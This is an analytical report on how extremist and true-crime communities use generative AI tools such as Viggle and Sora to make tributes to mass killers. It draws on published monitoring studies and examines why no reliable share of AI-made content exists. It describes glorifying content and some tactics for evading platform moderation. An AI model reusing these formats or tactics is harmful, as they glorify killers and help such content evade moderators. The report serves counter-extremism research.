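# AI-Generated Tributes to Terrorists and Mass Killers: What Monitors Find and Whether It Matters

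## What is an attacker tribute, and who made them before generative AI?

An attacker tribute is content that presents a real perpetrator of a terrorist or mass-casualty attack as admirable, lovable or worth imitating. Examples include a painting of a mosque gunman with a halo and a video of a school shooter dancing to a pop song. Online communities of the extreme right, supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, fans of school shooters, and groups that celebrate violence for its own sake all make them, though these communities have little else in common. For years they made tributes by hand. Since about 2024 they have also used generative AI, software that produces new images, video, sound or text from a description or a sample, and organisations that monitor extremism have begun to publish what they find.

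How much AI changes depends on what these communities could already do without it, which was a good deal.

### Tributes and their neighbours

A tribute can be just a flattering portrait, with no instructions for picking a target or building a weapon, but tributes and instructions often appear together. For example, extreme-right channels circulate "saints cards", graphics laid out like collectable trading cards. *The Lineage of Violence* (Lewis, 2023) found that each card gives an attacker's death toll and method, along with a reading list that leads to manifestos and documentaries.

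Organisations issue official propaganda under their own names, as Islamic State does through its media houses, while tributes come from admirers whom nobody commissioned. These categories can overlap too. *An 'Ode to Violence'* (Lucini, 2026) describes a clip whose maker took an official Islamic State video, pasted in the figure of a well-known militant and left the media house's logo showing.

News reports, documentaries and feature films also show attackers, sometimes at length, but they differ from tributes in how they present the person. That difference can be hard to tell from the footage alone, because fans take the same photographs and film scenes and turn them into praise by adding music and a caption. Mockery is even harder to classify. Graphika's *Close to the Edge* (2026) describes videos that ridicule attackers for killing too few people. Such a video insults one killer but still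 treats a high death toll as the goal, so it is closer to tribute than to satire.

### Who makes them, and why

On the extreme right, the practice is called saints culture. Macklin, in *Terrorgram*, places its centre in the Terrorgram Collective, a loose network of channels on the messaging app Telegram that promotes accelerationism, the belief that violence will hasten the collapse of liberal democracy and clear the way for a white state. Veneration, a community's lasting admiration of an attacker, is older than the network. Nazi Germany built a cult around Horst Wessel, an activist whom communists reportedly killed in 1930, and the American neo-Nazi James Mason praised racist murderers in a newsletter he published from 1980 to 1986. The present form took hold in March 2019, when supporters began calling the Christchurch mosque gunman a saint immediately after his attack. They then gave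 the title to later killers and to earlier ones. By 2020, a list of fifty saints was circulating on Telegram.

ASIS International's *Indictment Provides Insight into White Supremacist Terror* summarises the criteria for sainthood that US prosecutors attributed to two of the network's leaders: the attack must have a racial motive, be deliberate, promote white supremacy and kill someone. When a Turkish teenager stabbed five people outside a mosque in August 2024 and asked in his manifesto to be recognised as a saint, the network applauded him but refused him the title because he was not white. Yet the list of fifty includes the cult leader behind the Jonestown deaths of 1978, who had no clear link to white supremacy. Lewis reads his inclusion as a sign that fascination with killing itself played some part in the choice.

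Macklin calls the notion of martyrdom behind these tributes "somewhat elastic" because it includes men who surrendered and went to prison. He describes a steady stream of images urging followers to beat earlier death tolls, as if on a leader board. The people who make these images want more attacks. According to the US Justice Department in *Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke Delivers Remarks Announcing Charges*, one of the accused said that canonising mass shooters made aspiring attackers more willing to act.

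Supporters of Salafi-jihadism, the ideology of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, honour their attackers as martyrs, people who won paradise by dying for the faith. Lucini found tributes to the 9/11 hijackers, the organiser of the 2019 Sri Lanka bombings and the gunmen who attacked Moscow's Crocus City Hall in 2024. The Moscow gunmen lived to stand trial, so here too the idea of martyrdom is extended to attackers who survived. Lucini thinks the clips are meant to appeal to young people on platforms such as TikTok, and that they glorify violence more than they promote any cause. That judgement is based on videos whose makers chose to use a dance tool, so it may not hold for everything jihadist supporters produce.

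The True Crime Community (TCC) is an online fandom around killers, mostly non-violent and mostly young. CNA's *True Crime Community* (2026) stresses its debt to the "Columbiners", fans of the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, though ISD's *How the True Crime Community Generates Its Own Killers* follows fandoms of this kind back to the late 1980s, before the web. The fullest map of the community comes from Smith, Cadenhead and Broekaert (2026), in *True Crime Community*, an article in the journal CTC Sentinel, which divides it into four tiers:

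- Tier 1 is the mainstream audience for podcasts, documentaries and case files. Most of these people are curious about crime and go no further.
- In Tier 2, interest in a crime turns into attachment to the criminal. Members see a killer as a misunderstood anti-hero or a romantic interest, copy the killer's clothes, and make fan art, fan fiction and video edits.
- Tier 3 consists of small and often closed chats that overlap with extremist spaces. Members trade gore, deride one another as role-players and treat an actual attack as the proof of sincerity.
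- Tier 4 is the extremely small number who go on to plan or commit violence.

Tributes begin in Tier 2, whose members are also the most prolific posters. Smith and his two co-authors do not claim that people routinely move up the tiers, and other researchers define the community's outer boundary differently. ADL's *The True Crime Community (TCC)* excludes ordinary true-crime enthusiasts and makes admiration of violent criminals the defining feature. Readers therefore need to know which definition a claim about "the TCC" uses, because only the tiered definition includes a large podcast audience.

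*The 'True Crime Community Stoplight Model'* (Herberhold, 2026) instead sorts members by attitude. Romanticizers feel affection or desire for a killer, usually disown the violence, and set edits to light-hearted music. Idolizers condone the violence, imitate the killer's look and writing, and share crueller edits and memes. Identifiers believe they could carry out an attack themselves. Both schemes are based on their creators' observations of the community, including more than three years of undercover research by Herberhold. Neither gives the share of members in each category.

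Smith and colleagues put much weight on belonging as a motive. A teenager whose interest in killers would repel classmates finds friends in the TCC, and can gain status there by producing the most striking edits or the most detailed case analyses. Most users who posted introductions on the blogging site Tumblr in November and December 2025 gave an age under 18, and many said they were between 13 and 16. The attackers' politics matter little to this audience. ADL found a profile that honoured a white supremacist mass killer next to an Islamist one, with no sign that its owner saw a contradiction.

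Nihilistic violent extremism is violence, and the promotion of violence, driven by hatred of people or a wish for notoriety rather than by a political programme. ISD's *Beyond Extremism* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. The FBI's definition is wider and allows for political, social or religious goals that come from hatred of society. Smith and colleagues object that it could also cover jihadists and white supremacists. Kriner, in *Countering Violent Extremism*, describes members who pursue violence for its own sake, for notoriety, or to coerce others in the group.

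The Edgesphere is the wider subculture around these groups, and its members use the name themselves. They deliberately break social norms under a layer of irony, in ways that range from trolling to false emergency calls and the sexual extortion of minors. Researchers disagree on whether the TCC belongs to it. Edgesphere members admire spectacle, and they post about killers because it is the most offensive thing they can post. Smith and colleagues describe how members get used to shocking material, so each post must be worse than the last to get attention. It is hard to judge whether posts in such a setting are sincere. Graphika found that the people making videos about 764, a network that coerces children into self-harm and sexual abuse, did not consider themselves members of it and were turning it into a joke.

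### What people made by hand

Hand-made content is anything made without generative AI, including ordinary video edits and recordings of video games. Monitors describe this content but not how long it took to make, so the effort has to be inferred from the content itself.

The easiest tribute is naming an account after an attacker, which takes seconds. In GIFCT's *Addressing Youth Radicalization and Mobilization* (2026), researchers who collected 350 posts and profiles from the children's gaming platform Roblox found several users who had named themselves after extreme-right figures or attackers. Printing photographs of killers and arranging them on a bedroom wall, another TCC habit, takes little more time.

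Making posters, cards and calendars takes basic image editing and some research. Manzi (2024), in *‘Saints Culture’*, shows a calendar for January 2024 on which cakes mark birthdays, locks mark imprisonment, and bombs or particular weapons mark attacks. Somebody had to collect the dates, but the same template works for every month, and the channels forward the same cards on each anniversary. Manzi also found a T-shirt that gives the Oklahoma City bomber a halo and a mock-Renaissance canonisation scene. A convincing painting takes skill with a brush or photo-editing software. The style has spread beyond the extreme right. The examples in the Counter Extremism Project's *Luigi Mangione and the Mainstreaming of Accelerationist Saints Culture* include "saint" stickers of the man charged with killing an American health-insurance executive in 2024.

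A fan edit is a short montage of photographs and clips set to music, and a practised teenager with a phone app can probably make one in an evening. Drawings and fan fiction depend more on talent. A 24-minute film that the Terrorgram network released in 2022 probably took at least weeks to make. It celebrates 105 killers from 1968 to 2021, with a narrator, an electronic soundtrack and archive footage. Lewis cites it as evidence that the network put substantial resources into its saints.

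Re-cutting attack footage takes the same editing skills as making any other montage, but the attacker supplies the material. ADL says livestreamed attacks are popular partly because the recordings give fans something to cut into memes and edits. Smith and colleagues saw users add filters and songs to footage of killings, which turned it into entertainment.

Songs took more work because someone had to write, perform and record them. *Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) notes that researchers have long treated extremist music as a way into the movement. Fans without a band could set a video to an existing track. After the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, one TikTok user set an edit of the attacker to a 1990s dance hit.

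Games took the most work to make. Extremists were already altering commercial titles such as *Doom* to add their own characters and settings, according to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET). TCC members use the building tools in Roblox and Garry's Mod to recreate the site of an attack and the perpetrator's clothes and weapons. ADL counted more than 40 such games. Small groups that call themselves studios build the games, or save and redistribute them after Roblox bans them. Other fans post recordings of the gameplay. Building a school room by room and scripting what happens in it takes patience and some programming.

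So hand-made tributes covered nearly every medium, but unevenly. Anyone could make a collage, but only a minority had the skills to make original songs, good paintings or playable re-creations. Almost no one could make lifelike film of an attacker doing something he never did.

### What the AI tools do

A text-to-image generator turns a written description into a picture. To train the most common type, developers add random noise to millions of captioned images and teach a model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided at each step by the description. The user can specify a style as easily as a subject, and so can make a mock-Renaissance saint without knowing how to paint.

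Text-to-video generators extend the method to video, and must also keep a face, a coat or a corridor consistent from one frame to the next. Some also generate speech and sound. Graphika's analysts found that TCC and Edgesphere members relied heavily on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, until the company announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down. Some members had already begun to use Google's Veo 3 and the Chinese tools Kling, PixVerse and Hailuo.

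An image-to-video tool animates a still picture. Viggle, which launched in March 2024 and by Lucini's account had over 40 million users, makes a person in a picture perform a movement taken from a ready-made template or a clip the user uploads. The user needs no editing skill and does not have to write a text prompt. Viggle also has a feed with search, likes and followers, so a video can reach an audience within the app.

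Song generators such as Suno and Udio take a short description of a style and produce a finished recording, with instruments and a singing voice, in a few minutes. Users can write the lyrics themselves or let the software write them. Making such a recording used to require a band, or at least a competent home producer.

Voice-cloning software extracts the features of a person's voice from a recording, often a short one, and then reads any text aloud in that voice. It could imitate anyone whose speech survives in a video or a court recording.

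Character chatbots run on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products. A user describes a person's biography, opinions and manner of speaking, and the service sends this description to the model with each conversation so that it replies in that persona. Fan fiction is the most similar handmade form, but readers cannot converse with its characters.

The line between hand-made and AI content is less clear than this list of tools suggests. Graphika counts CapCut and Alight Motion among the AI video generation tools that fans use, but both are mainly editing apps, and a video made with either may contain no AI-generated material. Any count of "AI tributes" therefore depends on how the analyst classified such videos.

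### Who monitors this material

Most of what outsiders know about tributes comes from monitoring reports, in which analysts describe the extremist material they find by searching platforms and closed channels. A small group of organisations, with different sources of funding, publishes these reports.

Graphika is a company that sells intelligence about online activity to businesses and public-sector customers. It offers *Close to the Edge* free to readers who fill in a form and agree to receive its communications. Tech Against Terrorism, where Cadenhead works as an analyst, searches for terrorist content and alerts the platforms that host it. Its funding comes from governments and technology companies. GNET is the academic research arm of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies founded and finance. VOX-Pol is an academic network that began with a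 European Union research grant. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), ADL and the Counter Extremism Project are non-profits funded by grants and donations, and ISD's funders include governments. Some authors also have a personal stake. Herberhold, who created the Stoplight Model, works as a TCC specialist through her own company.

Firms that sell warnings about extremism and charities that raise money to fight it both benefit when there is more of it to report. That is a reason to check how each monitor searched, but not to dismiss what it found. The overlap between monitors is probably a bigger problem, so when two of them agree, it is worth checking whether they looked separately. Graphika takes its account of the TCC's tiers from Smith and colleagues and cites Lucini's article on dancing videos. ISD's *Beyond Extremism* was published through GNET after a GIFCT working group proposed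 it. Lopes's research on AI music appeared with GNET and again on VOX-Pol's site.

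## How much attacker propaganda is made with AI?

No reliable figure exists for the share of attacker tributes made with AI. Monitors have published totals for AI-made extremist material, but those totals include everything from translated speeches to racist cartoons. They have also counted posts that glorify attackers, usually without recording how they were made. For example, one count from November 2023 covered AI content, and another from the same month covered tributes.

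### The archive of 5,000 items

In early November 2023, Tech Against Terrorism published a briefing on how terrorists and violent extremists were using generative AI. *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, which announced the briefing, says the organisation's analysts had archived over 5,000 AI-made items from the online spaces where these groups share material. The briefing calls this a small fraction of what the organisation identifies each year, which suggests AI accounted for little of the propaganda its analysts were seeing. The announcement compares the 5,000 with all such material on the internet, which suggests the true total was much larger. Both statements can be true, but neither gives a percentage.

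The organisation illustrated its total with four findings:

- A technical-support group for Islamic State followers had published a guide to using ChatGPT without compromising their security.
- An Islamic State supporter claimed to have used an AI tool to transcribe and translate a message from the group's leadership.
- A channel on a messaging app, with 360 messages, shared racist, antisemitic and pro-Nazi images that allegedly came from an ordinary app in Google's store.
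- In four instances, an outlet that supports al-Qaeda had made posters from images that the analysts thought were very probably AI-generated.

As Tech Against Terrorism describes them, none of these is a tribute to an attacker, though the Nazi images and al-Qaeda posters could include some. *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?* (Wells, 2024) mentions a closer match from the same briefing, posters that Hamas's armed wing shared on its official channels after the attack of 7 October 2023, but those are official propaganda. Wells, who used to run research at the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Directorate, also cites press reports of AI images in which Western white supremacists and others admired Hamas's use of paragliders in that attack. Those images are tributes, but they come from other reporting, so they are not evidence about the 5,000.

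Dividing the 5,000 by the size of Tech Against Terrorism's whole archive would give a share that means very little. The organisation puts its verified archive at 53,990 files in an undated statement, so the share would be about 9%, but the two figures may be years apart and the archive holds only material that analysts have confirmed as terrorist or violent extremist.

The briefing also contains a taxonomy of six risks, which the organisation sets out again in Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*:

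- Media spawning: someone turns a single image or video into thousands of variants.
- Variant recycling: someone reworks old propaganda so that platforms no longer recognise it.
- Subverting moderation: someone designs material specifically to get past a platform's checks.
- Automated multilingual translation: a group puts written propaganda into many languages soon after publishing it.
- Fully synthetic propaganda: someone generates a speech, an image or an interactive environment from nothing.
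- Personalised propaganda: a group tailors its message to the people it wants to recruit.

All but the last of the uses in the taxonomy partly or wholly involve overwhelming or evading moderators. The taxonomy is built around committed extremists who produce recruitment material in bulk. It poorly describes a teenager who animates one photograph of a school shooter to amuse her friends and who may never have thought about evading anything. It also covers only what people could do with AI, not how often they did it.

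Tech Against Terrorism concluded that AI use was in an experimental phase. Wells accepted this, though he called the data set fairly small. In support, he cited an October 2023 study of the British far right that found no serious or sustained interest in using AI. Most of the conversations it examined were complaints about "woke" chatbots.

Only eight months later, Stalinsky, Purdue and colleagues (2024) at the Middle East Media Research Institute described "wholesale adoption" of AI by extremists of every ideology. The public summary of their report, *Neo-Nazis And White Supremacists Globally Look To Artificial Intelligence*, supports this with examples rather than a count, including a video of Hitler dancing before a stadium crowd, a German soldier with a halo, and songs that call for racist violence. Most of this material praises the Nazi regime or attacks minorities, so even if adoption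 was wholesale by mid-2024, extremists weren't mainly using AI to celebrate recent killers.

### One AI image among 24 posts

The Counter Extremism Project searched for tributes directly. An issue of its weekly bulletin, *Extremist Content Online*, reports that on 6 November researchers found 24 posts on X that glorified the Christchurch attack and the 2022 attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The bulletin gives no year for the search, but it also tracks a fundraiser that received its first donation in July 2023 and was still open on 13 November. The count therefore dates from 2023, close to the publication of Tech Against Terrorism's briefing.

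Eighteen of the posts were videos with clips from the Christchurch gunman's own recording, lasting from two seconds to more than two minutes. Two others used footage of the Buffalo attack. The rest included photographs praising the Christchurch gunman and one AI-generated image of him that encouraged violence against Muslims. It was the first AI image of him the organisation's researchers had found.

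One in 24 is about 4%, but that is a poor estimate of AI's share even for that week, because a single account had uploaded ten of the videos in five days. If its owner had posted ten AI pictures instead, AI would have made up nearly half the sample. The count is more useful for showing what material admirers already had. The attacker had supplied most of it, and the 18 Christchurch videos, none of which used AI, drew an average of 1,281 views each.

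Posts found in other searches also relied on the gunman's own material. An ISD study of TikTok, described by Vice, found that 16 of 33 posts glorifying the Christchurch massacre featured content he had made. RNZ (2025) reported that 38% of the content referred to the New Zealand government's Digital Safety Group in 2024 was related to the attack, but that figure does not measure how much of the content involved AI.

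The bulletin's other counts can't show a trend because they vary mainly with what the researchers were looking for. In the late summer of 2023, the Counter Extremism Project found eight videos on X, some of them video-game re-creations of the Christchurch attack. In January 2024, it found 37 accounts across three platforms, including 18 on TikTok that glorified or encouraged violence. That May, it reported 12 TikTok accounts promoting the Buffalo and Christchurch attacks. In a January 2026 sample, it found 15 pro-Islamic State accounts on Instagram and two that glorified Hamas.

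### Newer totals

The most useful recent total comes from *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (September 2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI content, and ISD uses it for jihadist material that supporters make wholly or partly with generative AI. Supporters put ideologues and attackers into popular formats such as dance videos and fan-style filters. La Tercera's *Slop Jihad* reports that Moustafa Ayad, an ISD researcher, identified 150 clips on TikTok from 71 accounts, with over 5.4 million views in total. He found only a limited number on Instagram and Facebook.

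This is much better evidence of regular use than anything from 2023, but it still isn't a count of tributes. One clip remakes an Islamic State execution video as a *SpongeBob SquarePants* cartoon, which celebrates the group's violence without honouring a particular attacker. The 150 also include clips of ideologues who preached but never attacked anyone. And we can't use the total to work out what share of pro-Islamic State videos were made with AI, because it leaves out those made without AI in the same months.

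AI content about an attack does not always honour the attacker. After the murders in Southport, England, in July 2024, an X account posted an AI image of knife-wielding men in traditional Muslim dress beside a crying child. The image drew around 900,000 views, according to CREST, a British research centre on security threats. Any total for AI-made extremist content would include it, though its purpose was to stir up anger at Muslims.

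The share of tributes made with AI would also need to be compared with how common AI content is in general. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025, and found AI-generated content in roughly a quarter of TikTok's results. A May 2026 study by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, put the share at nearly 60% of the videos TikTok showed to a new account. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* notes that Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-made content and that its reviewers made subjective judgements. The two studies' methods are too different for their figures to show growth. Still, if a quarter of ordinary search results involve AI, finding AI in a quarter of tributes would show only that people who make tributes use it about as often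 as other users.

### Why there is no trustworthy share

Analysts search where they expect to find material, so a count partly measures how well they know where to look. Vice reported that ISD researchers found 53 posts and accounts supporting the Christchurch gunman in a few hours. A similar study two years earlier had taken months and found just over half as many. The content may have multiplied, but the researchers may also have become better at finding it.

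Closed channels are a bigger gap, because outsiders can't search many of the chats where the TCC's most extreme members gather. Some researchers get in, but what they find depends on which groups admit them. The missing material could raise or lower any estimate of the AI-made share, because closed groups may use AI tools without content restrictions, or they may scorn AI content and trade real footage.

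It is also difficult to tell whether a video was made with AI. An analyst who finds one on a public feed usually has no record of how it was made, and looks for signs such as an extra finger, garbled lettering or a face that changes between frames. Newer models make these mistakes much less often, so analysts who rely on them could count fewer AI-made videos even as the real number rises. Identification was already uncertain in 2023, when Tech Against Terrorism described the al-Qaeda posters as "highly likely" AI-generated and said only that a particular app had allegedly been used to make the neo-Nazi images.

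Platform labels do not solve this. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts*, a study of accounts that post AI content at scale, estimates that TikTok itself labels under 1.38% of AI content. The account owners left about half of their AI content unlabelled.

Software can count copies of known footage much more reliably than it can count newly generated images. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil-rights organisation, loaded the Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo attack videos into a tool that searches more than 20 platforms and can recognise a fragment as short as one second, even after someone has distorted it. The tool works by matching fragments to the original video. A newly generated picture of an attacker has no original, so the software will miss it, and a comparison based on such software would make AI look rarer than it is.

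Editing apps such as CapCut make AI use harder to measure, since a finished video may not show whether its maker used the AI tools or the manual ones. GNET's *Create, Share, and Support* (2026) examines Islamic State supporters whose CapCut videos carry no media-house logo that analysts could use to trace their origin. The Counter Extremism Project found eight TikTok accounts glorifying white supremacist mass shooters. Some of the videos had altered tints and outlines, which either an ordinary filter or an AI one can produce. ISD's definition would include a manually edited video with one AI-generated background, while a stricter definition would exclude it.

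Researchers could get a better estimate by adapting the method of AI Forensics, which fixed its search terms in advance and classified every top result, whether or not it looked like AI. They could search one platform for a list of attackers' names every few months and measure what share of the tributes an ordinary user would find there visibly involve AI. This would miss closed channels and the most convincing fakes, but the results would be comparable over time.

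### Does AI augment this propaganda or transform it?

Tech Against Terrorism and Wells both thought early on that AI augments existing propaganda rather than transforming it. Tech Against Terrorism's analysts thought extremists were using it chiefly to supplement and speed up human work. Wells argued that in the vast majority of cases AI improves things terrorists could already do, such as making images and translating messages. He warned against assuming that they would adopt a tool quickly just because it was powerful, since they also consider its cost, its complexity and how well it fits their ideology and methods. He expected individual supporters to be the main early adopters, and thought they might eventually flood platforms with AI propaganda of uneven quality.

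Much of this has held up. Adam Hadley, founder and director of Tech Against Terrorism, said that terrorists were using AI to accelerate existing activities, as his organisation had predicted (quoted in ADF Magazine, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) also expects lower barriers to propaganda rather than an overnight change. Wells was also right about who would do the work. The makers of "Slop Jihad" are mostly young supporters, and "slop" refers to the material's low quality.

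The claim that use is limited and experimental is now out of date. ISD's 150 clips come from 71 accounts. Graphika found in 2026 that fans of killers had come to rely heavily on a video generator that OpenAI had only just unveiled when Wells was writing. Some makers of dancing-killer videos now take requests from commenters, according to a February 2026 GNET article. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* reports that the group's supporters also use AI to recreate its dead leaders on screen.

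It is harder to tell whether AI has also produced something new, partly because ISD and Hadley are describing different things. ISD sees a "fundamental transformation" in the look of jihadist propaganda, while Hadley's remark about acceleration concerned what terrorists can do operationally. A group's propaganda can change completely while its ability to carry out attacks stays the same. By September 2026, Hadley's emphasis had shifted to the growing volume and variety of AI material, which he told reporters was his main concern. He also said that users could come across content glorifying perpetrators without looking for it.

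The augmentation view fits some kinds of attacker tribute better than others. It fits generated saint cards, which somebody would otherwise have made in an image editor, and cartoon filters, which do roughly what earlier filters did. It fits lifelike video much less well, because hand-made tributes had almost no equivalent. Jihadist supporters seem divided over the new style. Ayad says some traditional followers dislike it and doubt that its makers are true believers, but accounts that used to share official propaganda have begun to repost it.

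## What do AI images and videos of attackers show?

AI images and videos of attackers mostly show them enjoying themselves. Men who murdered dozens of people are shown dancing outside the buildings they attacked, playing music to a crowd, riding a child's bicycle or falling in love, often with the death toll on screen. Many of the videos contain no visible violence. Four studies published in 2026 describe them in detail, and in a 2024 case, an Islamic State supporter used similar technology quite differently.

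### Who looked, and where

Lucini and two co-authors work at the Italian Team for Security, Terroristic Issues and Managing Emergencies (ITSTIME), which tracks extremist propaganda. While monitoring the extreme right, the TCC and supporters of Salafi-jihadism, they noticed videos made with Viggle, the image-to-video tool that makes people in pictures dance. They found the videos on TikTok and in Viggle's own app, where they searched for attackers' names and for terms linked to Islamic State. Their article gives no dates for the research, but some of the videos celebrate the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025, so at least part of it was done in the ten weeks or so before publication in late February 2026.

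Graphika studied the Edgesphere and the violent subgroups of the TCC, whose members it places between Tier 2 and Tier 3. It found most of the content on TikTok and X, with a few examples on Instagram, Pinterest, Tumblr and YouTube. The report's dates are slightly inconsistent. Graphika says it did the research between November 2025 and April 2026, but also that the research came before OpenAI announced Sora's closure, which was in March. Perhaps the analysts had collected most of the videos by then and spent the remaining weeks checking them. Either way, readers can't use the report to compare what fans did before and after the announcement.

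The widest comparison is *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*, a report for the Christchurch Call. The leaders of New Zealand and France launched the Call after the 2019 mosque attacks, and governments and technology companies signed up to 25 commitments on terrorist content online (explained in The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*). Two of the report's researchers, Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky, summarise its findings on images and videos in VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026). They compare four kinds of actor: Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, networks associated with nihilistic violence, and incels and other violent misogynists. (Incels, or "involuntary celibates", are men who blame women for their lack of a sexual relationship.) The researchers looked at how each group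 used a range of AI tools, so their results do not depend on one app's features.

*Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), the narrowest study, describes TikTok videos in which AI-generated cartoon fruit and vegetables torture and kill one another, some of them in the style of real extremist groups. Pugnana, who also works at ITSTIME, does not give a research period.

We can't tell from these studies how common AI tributes are. Lucini, Graphika and Pugnana publish examples but no totals, and VOX-Pol's account of jihadist and extreme-right images relies on words such as "frequently" and "typically". None describes a random sample. Lucini's reference to "mass utilisation" of Viggle by the TCC could mean fifty videos or fifty thousand. The studies also don't compare AI videos with hand-made tributes from the same accounts or the same months, so we can't tell whether fans who use AI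 make more tributes than before or have only changed how they make them.

The studies also overlap. Pugnana co-wrote the Viggle article, and both VOX-Pol and Graphika cite it, so their agreement about dancing attackers is not fully independent. Videos of attackers as DJs are better corroborated. Graphika and VOX-Pol both report extreme-right attackers shown as DJs, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found jihadist figures shown this way too. The Viggle article doesn't mention DJs, so these teams probably found such videos independently.

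### Dancing attackers and their death tolls

A typical Viggle tribute shows a well-known killer dancing near the scene of his attack, such as the Christchurch gunman near one of the mosques or the Buffalo gunman near the supermarket. Lucini found that the Christchurch gunman dominated the extreme-right videos, and attributes the gunman's continuing importance to the livestream of the attack. Many clips, including jihadist ones, use the same fashionable street dance, which mixes robotic movement and gliding. The number of people killed usually appears beside the dancer. In some extreme-right clips, a symbol next to the number shows the victims' religion.

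A clip of a killer doing a silly dance could be ridicule, but including the death toll makes that less likely because it presents the killings as a score. This resembles the leader board that Macklin described on Telegram, with most of the politics removed. Lucini notes that the extreme-right videos leave out the ideology behind the attacks and that the comments then supply it. Viewers ask what happened, and other users direct them to information about the attacker. A monitor who archived only the video would miss the comments that point viewers towards the killer's cause.

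School shooters were the most common subjects of the TCC's videos, followed by other people who had killed several victims, including American serial killers. Lucini thinks school shooters are popular because young users can easily identify them. Commenters' requests may also affect who appears. A fan can name a killer in a comment in a few seconds, and the maker then needs little more than a photograph and a dance template. A few makers could therefore supply many fans who never open the app.

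According to Lucini, people use the Viggle app to make tributes and post them to its feed, where others can find them by searching for an attacker or for Islamic State. Some of the jihadist clips show the attacker dancing against a plain green background, so that other users can easily replace it with another scene. If TikTok deletes a finished video, the original and its reusable parts may still be available in Viggle.

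Videos made with Viggle's free version carry a watermark, which remains when users post them elsewhere. The watermark helps analysts tell AI content from ordinary edits, and it makes Lucini's identification of these clips more reliable than most. It could also make Viggle seem more important than it is, because analysts are more likely to overlook videos from tools that leave no visible mark.

### From dances to lifelike scenes

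With Sora and similar generators, fans can make videos of entire invented events. Graphika calls these an evolution from the videos its analysts and others had seen before, which animated a single dancing figure with a death toll. Fans use the newer videos to re-enact attacks, make killers seem human, pair them romantically, or mock those who killed few people.

The re-enactments are often cheerful. In early November 2025, Graphika saw Russian-language users making videos of popular streamers attacking Central Asian and Black migrants, often in a subway. Later versions replaced the attacks with friendly gestures, which the analysts think was meant to evade moderation and make light of the violence. Edgesphere and TCC members shared similar re-enactments of murders, including one of the Columbine shooting, with toys in place of weapons and victims who often laugh along. Other videos show the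 Sandy Hook and Uvalde school shooters surrounded by smiling children. Some have voice tracks that excuse or glorify what the attacker did.

Hand-made games already let fans replay an attack. The AI-generated scenes go further by changing what happened, showing the victims apparently having fun with their killer. People who don't know the original attack may see only a strange but harmless video, so this material is hard for moderators to recognise.

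The humanising videos show killers putting on make-up, playing with animals or behaving in other ways that commenters call adorable. One shows the Sandy Hook shooter and a man who attacked an Austrian school in 2025 dressed as cats. Others show killers going free, such as the Buffalo gunman escaping from his trial. Romantic videos are popular with the same audience. Some portray the two Columbine attackers as a couple, while others pair two teenagers who attacked different American schools about five weeks apart. Romantic pairings like these are not new in the TCC, but AI video now makes the couples move and look like real people.

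People can also use AI to respond quickly to the news. In March 2026, police in Florida arrested a teenager for allegedly plotting to murder a classmate to bring the Sandy Hook shooter back to life. By the time Graphika finished its research in April, someone had made a video in which the shooter rejects the teenager. It is difficult to say whether the video honours the shooter, because it ridicules one of his admirers but treats him as a celebrity whose approval is worth having.

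Some videos mock attackers for low death tolls, for example by displaying a zero or counting people who survived their injuries as additions instead of deaths. One dismisses three attackers, and a boy who claimed an attack without giving evidence, as only playing a role. Graphika still regularly found positive comments about the attackers on such videos.

Some videos also change an attacker's race, which avoids the kind of objection that kept the Turkish teenager from becoming a Terrorgram saint. Graphika describes videos in which the 17-year-old who bombed a school in Jakarta becomes a blond, blue-eyed "Aryan" and gains entry to a mythical kingdom inside the Earth. Another puts a Black teenager who attacked a school in Tennessee into an SS uniform and gives him blue eyes. The joke both mocks and promotes racial purity, and a viewer can't tell from the videos alone which their makers intended.

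Edgesphere users treat victims as characters too. In a series of romantic comedies, a school shooter and a Japanese girl murdered in 1989 compete for the affection of a convicted child abuser. In other videos, victims of murder or sexual abuse claim that they deserved what happened. Most of these videos concern sex offenders rather than mass killers, so they are not attacker tributes, but the romantic comedies combine a tribute to one person with the humiliation of another. Anyone counting tributes would have to decide how to classify them.

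The evidence for a shift from dance videos to lifelike scenes comes from Graphika's routine monitoring. The report has no comparable set of videos from an earlier period, so we can't measure how quickly lifelike scenes spread. Fans seem to have added them to the dance videos, which they clearly have not abandoned. Lucini found dancing attackers in all three communities he studied, and an ISD report published that September listed dance videos among the three most-used formats for jihadist AI content.

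### One purpose or several?

Lucini concludes that the extreme right, the TCC and jihadist supporters all use Viggle to make catchy videos that glorify violence and death. VOX-Pol, by contrast, reports that the purpose and effects of AI images and videos "diverged significantly" between kinds of actor. The two studies looked at different things. Viggle is a dance app, so people who choose it will mostly make dance videos, whatever they believe, and will look more alike there than they do elsewhere.

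Macdonald and Czerwinsky examined a wider range of material and found much more variety. Some extreme-right images mixed Christian and Nazi symbols, some promoted Holocaust denial or antisemitic conspiracy theories, and others were lifelike pictures of ideologues. Tributes to attackers were also common. They showed attackers dancing, working as DJs, watching sport, or in scenes that were cute or deliberately offensive, typically with the number of people they had killed. VOX-Pol argues that such banal settings play down extreme violence and desensitise viewers to it, but a description of the images can't establish how they affect viewers.

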